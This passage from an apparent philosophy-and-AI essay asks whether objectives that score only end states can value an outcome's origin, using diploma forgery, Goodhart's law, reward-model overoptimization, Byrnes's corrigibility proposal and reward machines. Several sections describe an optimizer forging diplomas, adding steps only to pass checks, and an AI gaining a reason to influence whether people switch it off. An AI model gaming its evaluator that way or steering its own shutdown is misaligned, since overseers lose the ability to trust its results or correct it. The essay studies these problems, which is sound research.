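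The best evidence for this reading comes from research on celebrity possessions. In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) asked why people buy things that once belonged to film stars, and even to serial killers and dictators. They compared three explanations: the objects remind buyers of the person, other people would pay for them, and buyers believe in contagion. They found that market demand played some part, but contagion mattered most. People's willingness to buy an object changed greatly with how much the celebrity had touched it, and subliminal cues about contagion also affected their choices.

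The last finding in particular needs replicating. In 2025 Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews research plans before anyone collects data, accepted a plan by Chan and colleagues to replicate the celebrity studies. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* uses the same idea to explain why people may undervalue AI-generated pictures. On that account, viewers look for signs of human effort and movement as evidence that something of the artist passed into the work.

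Contagion can't explain all of these preferences. In the covered bridge experiment, an artist had painted each picture by hand in both versions of the story. The versions differed only in whether the second artist had copied the first, and people valued the second picture less when it was a copy. No famous person had worn or made the moon rock or the dinosaur bone, yet people in both countries preferred the originals. Saying that they thought the rock had kept some essence of the Moon comes close to saying that they cared where it came from.

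Hidden qualities are a better explanation in ordinary shops than in the duplicating-machine experiment, where participants were told that the copy was exact. Some may not have believed it. Real copies are nearly always worse than the original in some way, and people may find that hard to ignore.

The way researchers measure belief in contagion is also a problem. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of tapestries by the British artist Grayson Perry. Perry designed the tapestries on a computer, and computer-controlled looms wove eight copies of each. Visitors rated the tapestries' artistic quality and how far they agreed with statements such as "Each tapestry contains the true essence of Grayson Perry". Those who agreed more strongly also rated the tapestries higher. The same was true of 199 Americans who saw pictures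 of the tapestries online.

This is only a correlation, and visitors who loved the exhibition may have agreed with any flattering statement about it. The researchers tried to run an experiment by telling half the visitors about the looms before they gave their ratings and the other half afterwards. But some people turned back the pages of the questionnaire, and the information was available in the exhibition anyway.

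The visitors' agreement with the statements about Perry's essence averaged 4.90 on a scale from 1 to 7 among people who had read about the looms first and 5.19 among the others, a difference that could be chance. People can hardly have thought that Perry's touch had passed into cloth that a machine wove in another country. Perhaps saying that a tapestry contains his essence is a vivid way of saying that it is his work, which is a fact about the past. The comments on *Dawn* are just as ambiguous. One participant objected that the copy "has no soul", which suggests a belief about what is in the canvas now. Another pointed out a fact about its history, that the artist's hands had never touched it.

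The debunking reading probably explains part of what people pay for a star's clothes. It explains little about examinations or consent, because nobody thinks that passing an exam leaves a residue in the diploma. Liao and colleagues note that the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer also argues that valuing an object for whose hands have touched it is not simply a mistake. A collector could test herself by imagining she was certain that nothing of Kennedy was left in the sweater. If she would still want the one he wore rather than a duplicate, her goal is historical, and no finding about the sweater's material would change that. If she would accept the duplicate, her goal was about the sweater's present properties.

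### Sorting a dozen goals

We can use the stricter test for historical properties to sort goals without settling why people have them. We change only the past and ask whether the person still has what she asked for. In the table, a goal is "intrinsic" if any exact duplicate would satisfy it, and "historical" if the wrong past would make it fail, however good the present looks. A "mixed" goal combines a condition on the past with a present part that someone could reasonably want by itself.

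| Goal | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Intrinsic | Carbon with the right crystal structure is diamond, whether it formed underground or in a laboratory |
| A safe burrito | Intrinsic | It is safe if there is nothing harmful in it now |
| A working engine | Intrinsic | It runs properly or it doesn't, whoever repaired it |
| Restored health | Mixed | Health is a present condition, but it has to return to the person who lost it |
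| A chair | Mixed | A sitter needs only a suitable shape and strength, while a collector may need a particular maker |
| A home-cooked meal | Mixed | Its taste is a present feature, but someone has to have cooked it at home |
| A benchmark score that shows ability | Mixed | The ability is present, but the score is evidence of it only if it came about in the right way |
| An heirloom returned to its owner | Historical | It has to be the object that the family handed down |
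| A painting by a named artist | Historical | That artist has to have painted it |
| An examination pass | Historical | The candidate has to have taken the examination and met the standard |
| Informed consent | Historical | The patient has to have understood the operation and agreed to it beforehand |
| A fair election | Historical | People have to have voted freely, and officials have to have counted the votes properly |

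A small change in wording can move a goal to another row. Marsh and Hick cite evidence that laboratory diamonds sell for much less than mined ones with the same chemical structure, so a buyer who insists on a natural diamond has a historical goal. If no germs reached the food, a burrito is safe even if the kitchen was dirty, and a hygiene certificate is only evidence that the burrito is safe. Whether it is safe for a customer with a nut allergy also depends on the customer, but still only on the present. Whether it is halal depends partly on how the animal was slaughtered.

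Restored health is usually less historical in practice than it looks. The patient must have been ill, but she already was when she asked for help, and nothing the doctor does will change that. The same patient must also end up healthy, so the doctor could not succeed by replacing her with a healthy duplicate, as lightning replaces Davidson in his Swampman example. But it makes no difference to her health which drug or hospital makes her well. If the doctor treats her against her will, she may recover completely and still have a serious complaint. That complaint is about consent, a separate goal that most patients don't think to mention.

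Whether a home-cooked meal is a historical goal depends on who is asking for it. A commuter who is tired of sandwiches may be happy with a good stew from a restaurant. A girl who asks her father to cook her birthday dinner wants him to have made it, and she would be disappointed to learn that he had poured the restaurant's stew into the family casserole dish. She cares about who cooked the meal and the effort he put in, but not about which pan he used or how he got to the shops. A ready-made sauce is harder to classify because it replaces some of the effort, and families disagree about how much of that is allowed.

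A benchmark is a standard set of problems for measuring what an AI system can do. Suppose two identical systems each have a recorded score of 90 per cent. The first worked through the problems, while the second copied the answers from a file, and nobody kept a log. The systems are equally able, just as Nadia and Ruth are equally good at surveying, but only the first score is evidence of that ability. A buyer who cares about the ability can ignore both scores and set new problems. A researcher who wants to publish the score needs to know whether the system had help that the rules exclude, but not which computer it ran on.

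It hardly matters who returns the heirloom ring, or how, as long as it is the same ring. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* gives the example of a woman who has kept her wedding dress. A finer and more expensive dress could not replace it because it would have no connection with her history. Marsh and Hick also cite a study in which children refused exact copies of their own toys.

For a painting, by contrast, the main question is who made it, and people disagree about how much of the work the artist has to do in person. Participants in the study of *Dawn* gave great weight to whether the artist did the work personally. Yet everyone agrees that the tapestries in Leeds are Perry's, although he wove none of them, because the design is what counts in that kind of art. A painter's brand of paint, or which hand she paints with, doesn't affect whether the picture is hers.

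Consent to surgery has to come from the right person, and she has to know what the surgeon intends to do. It doesn't matter whether she signs on paper or on a screen, or how much effort she puts into deciding. A fair election also depends on the free choices of particular people. Officials can count the northern districts first, or use machines instead of clerks, without making the election less fair, as long as the machines don't let anyone alter the votes.

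The same is true of examinations. A candidate may write in pencil or ink, but a calculator may be forbidden in an arithmetic test because it would do the work that a pass is supposed to give her credit for. A route can matter for the same reason. A runner may travel to the start of a marathon however she likes, but she hasn't run the marathon if she covers six of the miles by taxi.

We can find such limits by changing one detail at a time, such as the pencil, the calculator or the taxi, and asking whether the person still has what she wanted. People usually answer easily once they hear the case, but few could have listed all the details in advance. A father who has promised to cook dinner may not know whether ready-made sauce would keep his promise until he is standing in the shop.

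## Why does an optimizer that scores end states ignore origin?

A father who wonders whether using ready-made sauce would keep his promise is thinking about how the dinner is made. An objective of the form $u(s_T)$ leaves that out because it scores only the dinner on the table. Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one kind of pizza for another, cycling through the same kinds. If he cares only about which pizza he ends up eating, he is wasting his money. But if he enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen, he is getting what he paid for, and a score based only on the final pizza would not include that enjoyment.

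An optimizer that scores only end states can't rank an earned diploma above a forged one when both histories end in the same state, because the end state doesn't determine the diploma's origin. The proof takes four steps, and only the first is open to serious dispute.

### Two histories with one end state

Let $H(h)$ be 1 if the holder earned the diploma in history $h$, and 0 if she didn't.

1. There are two histories, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that finish in the same end state $s_T$, although $H(h_1) = 1$ and $H(h_2) = 0$.
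2. If $H$ were a function of the end state, some rule $g$ would give $H(h) = g(s_T)$ for every history that finishes in $s_T$.
3. Then $g(s_T)$ would have to be 1 because of $h_1$ and 0 because of $h_2$, which is impossible.
4. So $H$ is not a function of the end state.

Because the two end states are identical, the scoring function $u$ gives them the same score, whether it is a one-line rule or a neural network trained on a million diplomas. Making $u$ more accurate wouldn't change that.

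The same reasoning applies to larger goals, such as Byrnes's example of people remaining in control of an AI system. A ranking of distant future states can't express this goal, because the system could take control away from people now and give it back before those states occur.

The first step of the proof depends on what the end state includes. If it includes only the diploma and the register, a good forger can match both. If it also includes a film of the examination hall that nobody can alter, earning the diploma and forging it lead to different end states, and the proof no longer applies. If it includes unspent money, an objective that gives any value to savings will rank the forgery higher, because forging a diploma usually costs less than earning one.

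### Estimating origin from past cases

An evaluator who can't read $H$ off the end state can still estimate it. Suppose investigators look into the histories of 100 people who hold a surveying diploma and have a matching entry in the register. They find that 98 of them earned it. The probability that someone earned a diploma, given an end state of this kind, is then

$$P(H \mid s_T) = \frac{98}{98 + 2} = 0.98.$$

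As long as new cases come from the same population, an evaluator who gives every such diploma the score $q$ has an average squared error of $0.98(1-q)^2 + 0.02q^2$, which is smallest when $q = 0.98$.

The estimate works well for an employer choosing among people who already have diplomas, since about 98 in 100 of them earned theirs. But it is a count of what people did, and it stays accurate only while they keep earning and forging diplomas in the same proportions. Forgery may be rare because it is difficult or because most people are honest. The figure is 0.98 either way, but the two explanations lead to very different predictions about a planner that is good at forgery and has no scruples.

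### Ten diplomas or four thousand

Suppose a charity wants as many people as possible to earn the diploma. It gives an optimizer 4,000 hours of work to allocate and an objective that adds 0.98 for every diploma with an entry in the register. Getting one person through the course and the examination takes 400 hours, while forging a diploma and its register entry takes one hour.

If the optimizer spends the whole budget on teaching, ten people earn diplomas and the plan scores $10 \times 0.98 = 9.8$. If it spends everything on forgery, it produces 4,000 diplomas and scores $4{,}000 \times 0.98 = 3{,}920$, so it chooses forgery. According to the charity's estimate, about 3,920 of the new holders earned their diplomas, but none of them did.

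A plan can also combine the two methods. With $x$ earned diplomas and $y$ forged ones, the optimizer maximises $0.98(x + y)$ subject to $400x + y \le 4{,}000$. Each earned diploma takes as much work as 400 forgeries, so the higher the total, the fewer diplomas can be earned.

| Total number of diplomas | Most that people could have earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 409 | 9 | 400.82 |
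| 2,005 | 5 | 1,964.9 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 3,920 |

If the charity discovered the fraud and corrected its estimate, each diploma would score 98/4,100, or about 0.024, because only 98 of the 4,100 diplomas now in its sample were earned. On the next round, ten earned diplomas would score 0.24 and 4,000 forged ones would score about 96. Forgery would still score 400 times higher, because the correction lowers the scores of earned and forged diplomas by the same factor.

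Limiting the quantity would reduce the damage. If the charity asked for one diploma for one student, both methods would score 0.98, and the choice would depend on how the optimizer breaks ties. If it chose the cheaper plan, the student would get a forgery, but only one diploma would be forged.

### Why the estimate stops holding

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Very high values of a measure may occur only in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. Someone may raise the measure by a method that bypasses the goal. Other people may exploit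 the measure for their own purposes.

The charity's problem is mainly that someone can forge a diploma without passing the examination. Passing normally leads to a diploma, so a diploma is evidence of a pass, but printing one doesn't make anyone pass. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes her students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes someone who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and decides to start practising.

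*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how selecting for high scores could go wrong when the scores come from a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. If informative answers tend to be longer, the program may learn to favour length. Selecting the answers it scores highest would then produce longer answers that are no better. A careful reader could discover this by reading the answers, because their quality is a feature of the text. But she couldn't detect a perfect forgery of a diploma by examining it, because it differs from a real one only in its origin.

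A thought experiment can help separate the effect of wanting an end state from that of searching for the best way to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has no malice, and a better description of the end state would have required her to be alive.

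Suppose a typical applicant instead set the pump to reset time until she had a diploma and an entry in the register. The pump would produce the diploma in whatever way such diplomas ordinarily come about, so in 98 cases out of 100 she would have earned it. The estimate still holds because the pump doesn't change how likely earning a diploma is relative to forging one. The charity's optimizer compares the costs of the two routes instead, so the rarity of forgery in the past has no effect on its choice. Even the pump would become unreliable if someone asked for 4,000 new diplomas by tomorrow morning, because nobody could earn that many overnight and the most likely way to get them would be to print them.

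Optimization doesn't always ruin a measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that pushing a measure higher becomes useless when very large gaps between the measure and the goal it stands for are common enough, and harmful when they are more common still. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.

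In the charity's case, the gap is the number of forgeries. At 1 unit each, there can be 4,000 of them, while people can earn at most ten diplomas, so any very high total must consist almost entirely of forgeries. If each forgery took 500 units, there could be at most eight, and the total could reach its maximum of ten only if people earned every diploma.

### When earning is cheaper

So if forging cost 500 units, the same optimizer with the same objective would put ten people through the examination and forge nothing. Its objective neither favours nor penalises examinations. We can explain why it forges diplomas when forgery is cheap without supposing that it wants to deceive the charity. For the same reason, its good behaviour when forgery is expensive is no evidence that it will behave well when forgery is cheap.

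Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study the same problem in people who respond to a scoring rule. Their paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, while the evaluator sees only results such as test scores. They prove that under any scoring rule that rewards better results, the person will put no effort into the action the evaluator wants if other actions can produce the same results with less effort.

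The charity is in this position because producing a diploma takes 400 units of teaching, while forgery can produce one with a single unit. So the charity can't fix the problem by changing how many points it gives for a diploma.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove the converse. If no other combination of actions can match the desired action's results with less effort, some weighted sum of those results will make the desired action the best choice. In their example, studying raises a student's marks on both a test and her homework, but she could also cheat on the test or look up the homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to each, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 marks to only one. Cheating or copying is the faster way to raise either mark alone. But if the teacher weights the two marks equally, an hour of studying adds 4 marks to the total and an hour of cheating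 or copying adds 3, so a student who wants the highest total will study.

The charity could use this result by testing people's surveying as well as counting diplomas. Teaching someone produces both a diploma and a skilled surveyor, while forgery produces only a diploma. If faking the skill costs as much as teaching it, teaching becomes the best plan once the test counts more than 399 times as much as the diploma. However, the test rewards a skill that people have at the end, so if the optimizer could find people who were already good surveyors, it would forge diplomas for them.

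A score can encourage real improvement even if it gives no direct credit for it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates gaming, which changes only the prediction about a person, from improvement, which also changes the quality the evaluator cares about. To put one of the paper's examples into round numbers, suppose a firm hires on interview scores alone. An applicant who only rehearses her answers needs $b^2$ units of effort to raise her score by $b$ points. She needs only $b^2/2$ units if she also does $b$ hours of real practice, because practice makes the rehearsal easier.

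Suppose each point is worth one unit of effort to her. If she only rehearses, the best she can do is gain half a point for a quarter of a unit of effort, a net gain of a quarter of a unit. If she also practises, she can gain a whole point for half a unit, a net gain of half a unit. So she will practise, even though the firm never measures practice.

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds a similar pattern with four scoring rules that give no weight to the features the evaluator wants, because nobody can observe them directly. The agents in the model still put significant effort into those features, since improving them also raises the features the rules do score.

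These results are encouraging, but an evaluator has to know a lot to use them. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that produces improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause which. The charity would also need to know how difficult or expensive every method of forgery is, including methods nobody has tried yet.

### What a detector can respond to

In *Confusion and dependence in uses of history*, Slutsky (2010) gives a general reason why nobody could build the charity a machine that directly detects earned diplomas. He argues that changing only a thing's past never changes its behaviour, except by chance. He first makes this point about two identical paintings and a cracked mirror, then extends it to all the sciences.

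A detector gives a reading because something affects it, for example by reflecting light into it, so a machine that seems to detect an object's origin is responding to a trace of that origin. Officials exposed the Portuguese fraud in the same way, by finding two notes with the same serial number, which is a present fact about the notes.

Past events can affect later measurements only through what they leave behind. The registrar's signature in June left ink on Nadia's diploma, and a scanner can read that ink in December. If a forger had put the same ink in the same places, the scanner would give the same reading.

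Slutsky accepts that history explains where things are and how common they are. Geologists look for oil in certain areas of sedimentary rock because of how oil forms, but the oil's behavior depends only on its present properties and surroundings. The figure of 98 in 100 describes how common earned diplomas are, so history explains it very well. A scanner's response to a single diploma depends on the paper in front of it.

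He notes one apparent exception in standard accounts of quantum mechanics, where the past of entangled particles seems to affect what they do now. He thinks living things are too large for this to matter, and the same should be true of diplomas.

Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, disputes that causes have to be so local. He argues that beliefs and desires cause behaviour even though their content depends partly on things outside the thinker. He agrees that someone's exact double would move in the same way, but he thinks a cause should be in proportion to its effect, and that an outside fact sometimes fits better than a list of internal details. In his example, a contestant wins a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly true. Listing her particular beliefs would explain less, because she would also have won if the questions had been different.

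We could say something similar about an experienced bank inspector. Suppose she would have caught a forger's notes by the ink, the paper or the numbering, whichever he got wrong. The best explanation of why she rejected them may then be that they were forgeries. The notes' history helps explain what she does, but it doesn't help her detect perfect duplicates, because to catch a forgery she has to see some present difference between it and a real note.

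### Does the present state of the universe fix the past?

The first step of the proof assumes that two different histories can finish in the same end state. This is impossible if end states are complete descriptions of the world and the laws and the present together determine the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the laws and the present do determine the past in many physical theories, if those theories are deterministic at all.

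Let $S_T$ be the complete state of the universe at the end of a plan, down to the last particle. If the laws work in this way, some function $g$ would satisfy

$$H(h) = g(S_T).$$

Forging a diploma would always leave the universe slightly different from earning one, if only in the movement of air in the forger's workshop. An optimizer that scored only end states would therefore still prefer earned diplomas if it applied $g$ to the complete state.

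This is the best objection to the indifference argument, and it succeeds for complete states if the laws are deterministic in the way it assumes. The encyclopedia reports no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out. Even if it is true, the objection gives an evaluator very little it can use.

$H$ is not a function of the diploma's own state, and even a complete description of the Earth might not be enough to determine $H$. The encyclopedia illustrates this problem for predictions. Mary stays outside because a bright star catches her eye, but a month ago that starlight hadn't yet reached the solar system. To predict what she does from the state of the world a month earlier, we would need to know everything within one light-month. Reconstructing the past raises the same difficulty. Light that left the examination hall through a window in June has travelled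 half a light-year by December, and the state from which we would have to reconstruct the examination includes that light.

An incomplete description may fit more than one past. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, demonstrates this with an example. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 the egg is cooked, she remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has filmed her doing it. Elga assumes that the laws are deterministic and reversible, imagines shifting a few molecules in the pan at 8:05, and works out what must have come before.

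If we run the real events backwards, vibrations in the pan and the air converge on the egg with perfect coordination and throw it up into its shell. If we shift the molecules first, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the vibrations never converge. The egg stays in the pan, and as we go further back it cools and eventually rots. So in the altered history Gretta never cracked the egg. It formed in the pan as a puddle of rotten slime and gradually became fresh. Her memory and the neighbour's film still exist at 8:05, but both are false.

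Elga's example shows that, contrary to David Lewis's claim, the laws of nature allow all the traces of an event to exist without the event. Two complete states that differ only in the positions of a few molecules can have entirely different pasts. Any description that leaves out those molecules is the same for both states, so the first step of the proof holds for every evaluator that doesn't track individual particles.

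The altered history would require an extremely unlikely coincidence, so it gives nobody a reason to doubt what they had for breakfast. In practice, a competent forger is a much bigger problem. The example shows only that more traces can make a past event more probable without ever proving it. Even judging what is probable depends on an assumption about the past. The great majority of the microscopic arrangements that would look like Gretta's kitchen at 8:05 have pasts like the altered one. Physicists usually rule these out by assuming that the universe began in a highly ordered state.

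An evaluator also could not calculate $g$, even with the complete state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power to predict its future. Reconstructing the past from every particle's position would presumably be no easier.

### Plans that change the evidence

An evaluator who stops relying on complete states can still collect more traces of an object's origin. This works well for a geologist studying a meteorite, because its crust doesn't change in response to her tests. But an optimizer chooses its plan by how well the end state scores, so the plan can include steps whose only effect is to pass the evaluator's checks.

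Suppose the charity starts examining the ink on each diploma and gives no score to those that fail. If the correct ink adds 1 unit to the cost of a forgery, the optimizer will buy it. It can now afford only 2,000 forgeries, which score 1,960, still far more than the 9.8 it could get by teaching. If every further check also added 1 unit, the charity would need 400 checks in total before forging a diploma cost more than earning one. A single check that added 400 units would have the same effect.

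In a reversible world, these extra steps don't destroy the evidence of what happened. If a forger burns his practice sheets, the information about them survives in the ash, heat and smoke, but it is spread over so many particles that nobody can recover it.

If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the complete present state determines an outcome's origin. The argument that an end-state score ignores origin then holds only when the evaluator's description of the state leaves something out. Even with an incomplete description, the score can track origin if no fraudulent plan available to the optimizer ends in a state that the evaluator would describe the same way as a genuine one.

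This condition depends on the optimizer's abilities as well as the description. A watermark may stop a clerk with a photocopier but not a system that can design its own paper or break into the register. Good behaviour by a weaker optimizer is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one will behave, even under the same checks.

Even with the function $g$, an evaluator would still have to think about the past. Whoever wrote $g$ down would first have to decide which histories count as earning a diploma, including how to treat calculators and clerical errors, and then translate all of those histories into arrangements of particles. The result would be a score on histories expressed as a score on end states, and scoring the histories directly would be much easier.

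## Can origin be written into an AI's objective?

A score on whole histories, $U(h)$, can rank an earned diploma above a forged one even if both plans lead to the same end state. For example, we could give 1 to every history in which the holder passed the examination and 0 to all others. But someone still has to specify which histories get a 1, in a form a computer can apply. Choosing to score histories doesn't help with this, because such a score can favour any set of histories.

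### A score for every behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour whatsoever is the best possible behaviour under some score on histories. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch, and let $\pi$ be the rule that gives its next movement after any sequence of events. Then define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ gives,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

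The robot always scores 1, and no other behaviour could score higher. The same method produces one score that a diligent student maximises and another that a forger maximises.

Shah was answering the argument that an advanced AI must pursue goals in the world because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources, like the customer who keeps paying to swap pizzas. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that requiring consistent preferences doesn't rule out any behaviour, since a system might prefer the history it produces to every other. People often have such preferences. AI Impacts gives the example of an airline boasting that it has "money pumped" a customer who paid to fly out and home again. She ended up where she started, but she wanted the trip.

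*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point but replies that if modelling a system as a maximiser is a good idea, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it. This seems right. $U_\pi$ only restates the robot's movements, so it can't help anyone predict them.

$U(h)$ can express any goal about the past, but we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises some $U(h)$. Nobody can score histories one at a time either, because ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give $10^{20}$ sequences of actions. A usable score needs a short rule that picks out the right histories, and people have tried to supply one with concepts, logic and examples.

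### Two ratings for each plan

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes wanted an AI that people can switch off or correct, and that neither resists this nor tries to bring it about. He doubted that any ranking of future states could produce such an AI, so he sketched one that rates how well each plan fits each of two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the two ratings and picks a plan that does well on both.

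The second concept covers what happens during the plan as well as afterwards. Byrnes compares it to "going to the football game", which includes what people do on the way, what they expect to happen there and what they expect to follow. People recognise such things easily, and he expects future AI systems to as well. "People will earn their diplomas" is a concept of the same kind.

Byrnes considers whether the AI might rewrite itself to drop the second rating. The AI would reject a plan to do that because it would fit "the humans will remain in control" very badly, although the AI might still change itself by accident. He also accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. In his view, how an AI would learn such concepts and what it would do where they break down are important unsolved questions.

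One commenter objected that the proposal was too abstract to assess and asked Byrnes to write it down as mathematics for a toy environment. The commenter suspected that if an AI multiplied the two ratings and searched hard enough for the highest product, it would find a plan nobody wanted. The charity that wants people to earn diplomas could have this problem. Suppose its optimizer multiplies the number of diplomas by a rating from 0 to 1 for how well the plan fits "people will earn their diplomas". With 4,000 hours, it can teach ten people or forge 4,000 diplomas:

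$$10 \times 1 = 10, \qquad 4{,}000 \times 0 = 0.$$

So far the optimizer prefers teaching. But it could instead give each person a short quiz that nobody can fail and then print a diploma. This plan takes two hours per person and produces 2,000 diplomas, so the optimizer will choose it if its rating is even slightly above 0.005. A very small error in rating the quiz can therefore lead to the wrong choice. If the charity asked for only one diploma, the same error would do no harm.

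Another commenter pointed out that researchers had already scored histories. One earlier paper on switching AI systems off defined reward on histories, and another scored each sequence of an action, an observation and a second action. Byrnes conceded that he hadn't read the first. So scoring end states can't be the only reason researchers have failed to find a satisfactory design.

A third objection is that even a complete history leaves out what would have happened if people had acted differently. People want to be able to switch the AI off, and whether they can depends on what would happen if they tried. If the score compares histories in which they press the switch with histories in which they don't, the AI has a reason to influence whether they press it. The commenter concluded that Byrnes needed a score that accounts for what would have happened otherwise.

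This applies to some ordinary historical goals too. Suppose officials count the votes honestly but would have falsified the result if the other side had won. The voting and counting go exactly as they would in a fair election, yet many people would deny that this one was fair. A score on histories can reflect this difference only if the histories describe the officials' intentions as part of each state.

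Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to put such concepts into mathematics, and that he had meant only to show that the approach isn't doomed. He also agreed that powerful AI systems will need some preferences about the distant future. A March 2023 post developed the idea, and about two years later he wrote that he had become somewhat more sceptical of it.

### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

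Computer scientists have made more progress with goals they can state exactly. In reinforcement learning, a program gives a system numerical rewards as it acts, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state or on a single step. The score of a history is then the sum

$$U(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

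where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Such a sum can do more than a score on the end state. If the charity can observe every step, it can give a reward when examiners pass a candidate and none when someone prints a forgery. But a Markov reward can't make the reward for one step depend on an earlier step that left no trace in the current state.

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studies goals that depend on past events, such as a robot that should get a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. The paper expresses such conditions in a logic with terms for "previously", "at some time in the past", "always in the past" and "since". Small differences in wording can change which deliveries earn a reward. If the robot gets a reward whenever it delivers coffee and someone has asked at some time in the past,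 a single request makes every later delivery earn a reward. A stricter formula rewards only the first delivery after each request, and another adds a deadline.

Their main result is a procedure that turns any condition in this logic into an ordinary Markov reward by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. It works because a statement about the past can usually be split into a part about now and a part about one step ago. "Someone has asked for coffee" is true now if someone is asking now or if it was already true a step ago. Let $q_t$ be 1 if someone asks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The robot then needs only one extra number, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

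$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, q_t).$$

Once anyone asks, $m$ becomes 1 and stays there. The robot can forget who asked, when, and everything else that happened that day.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some simple tasks cannot be expressed without such additions. Their main example has the form of XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true. To illustrate, suppose a hospital robot must give a patient one dose of a drug each day, in the morning or the evening, and nothing in the evening state shows whether the patient has already had it.

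Let $x_1$ be the reward for giving the dose in the morning and $x_0$ the reward for not giving it, with $y_1$ and $y_0$ for the evening. The four possible days have these scores:

| Morning | Evening | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | No dose | Yes | $x_1 + \gamma y_0$ |
| No dose | Dose | Yes | $x_0 + \gamma y_1$ |
| Dose | Dose | No | $x_1 + \gamma y_1$ |
| No dose | No dose | No | $x_0 + \gamma y_0$ |

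The two correct scores add up to $x_0 + x_1 + \gamma(y_0 + y_1)$, and so do the two incorrect ones. If both correct days scored higher than both incorrect days, the correct scores would have a higher total, so no choice of rewards works. If the robot keeps a chart that shows whether the patient has had the dose, the evening reward can depend on the chart, which solves the problem.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. They found an efficient way to check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, to construct that reward. They left out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

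### A machine that remembers one thing

A reward machine is a convenient way to add the missing memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the idea, which dates from 2018. The machine has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them when certain events happen in the world. The reward for a step depends on the machine's state as well as on the step.

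Suppose we want a robot to enter a room only after asking permission. A machine with two states, "has not asked" and "has asked", is enough.

| Machine's state | Event | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not asked | The robot asks | 0 | The state changes to "has asked" |
| Has not asked | The robot enters | 0 | The task ends |
| Has asked | The robot asks again | 0 | The state stays the same |
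| Has asked | The robot enters | 1 | The task ends |

A robot gets 1 if it asks before entering but 0 if it walks straight in, because the machine is then still in the state "has not asked". The robot ends up in the same place either way. If we count the machine's state as part of the state of the world, the reward is Markov again.

The robot also has to keep track of which state the machine is in. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a coffee-making robot that doesn't keep track of orders. It may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how often people want it and how much it costs to make.

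This machine does what the table specifies, which may not be what we meant. The robot gets its reward even if the person inside says no, because the table requires only that it ask. It also gets the reward if it asks on Monday and walks in on Friday. Both faults are easy to fix once someone notices them. We could fix the first by replacing "the robot asks" with "someone inside agrees", and the second by adding states that count down to a deadline.

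Some conditions are beyond any reward machine. Suppose each permission allows one entry, and the robot may collect any number of permissions before using them. The number of requests has no limit, so a machine with $n$ states must be in the same state after $i$ requests as after $j$ requests, for some $i < j$. It then treats the robot the same way from that point on. But the robot is allowed $j$ entries after $j$ requests and not after $i$, so the machine must be wrong in one of the two cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can't count without limit and that a richer kind of goal would need an external memory.

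This hardly matters for most everyday goals. If nobody may hold more than four unused permissions, five states are enough to count them. A university that allows three attempts at an exam needs to count only to three.

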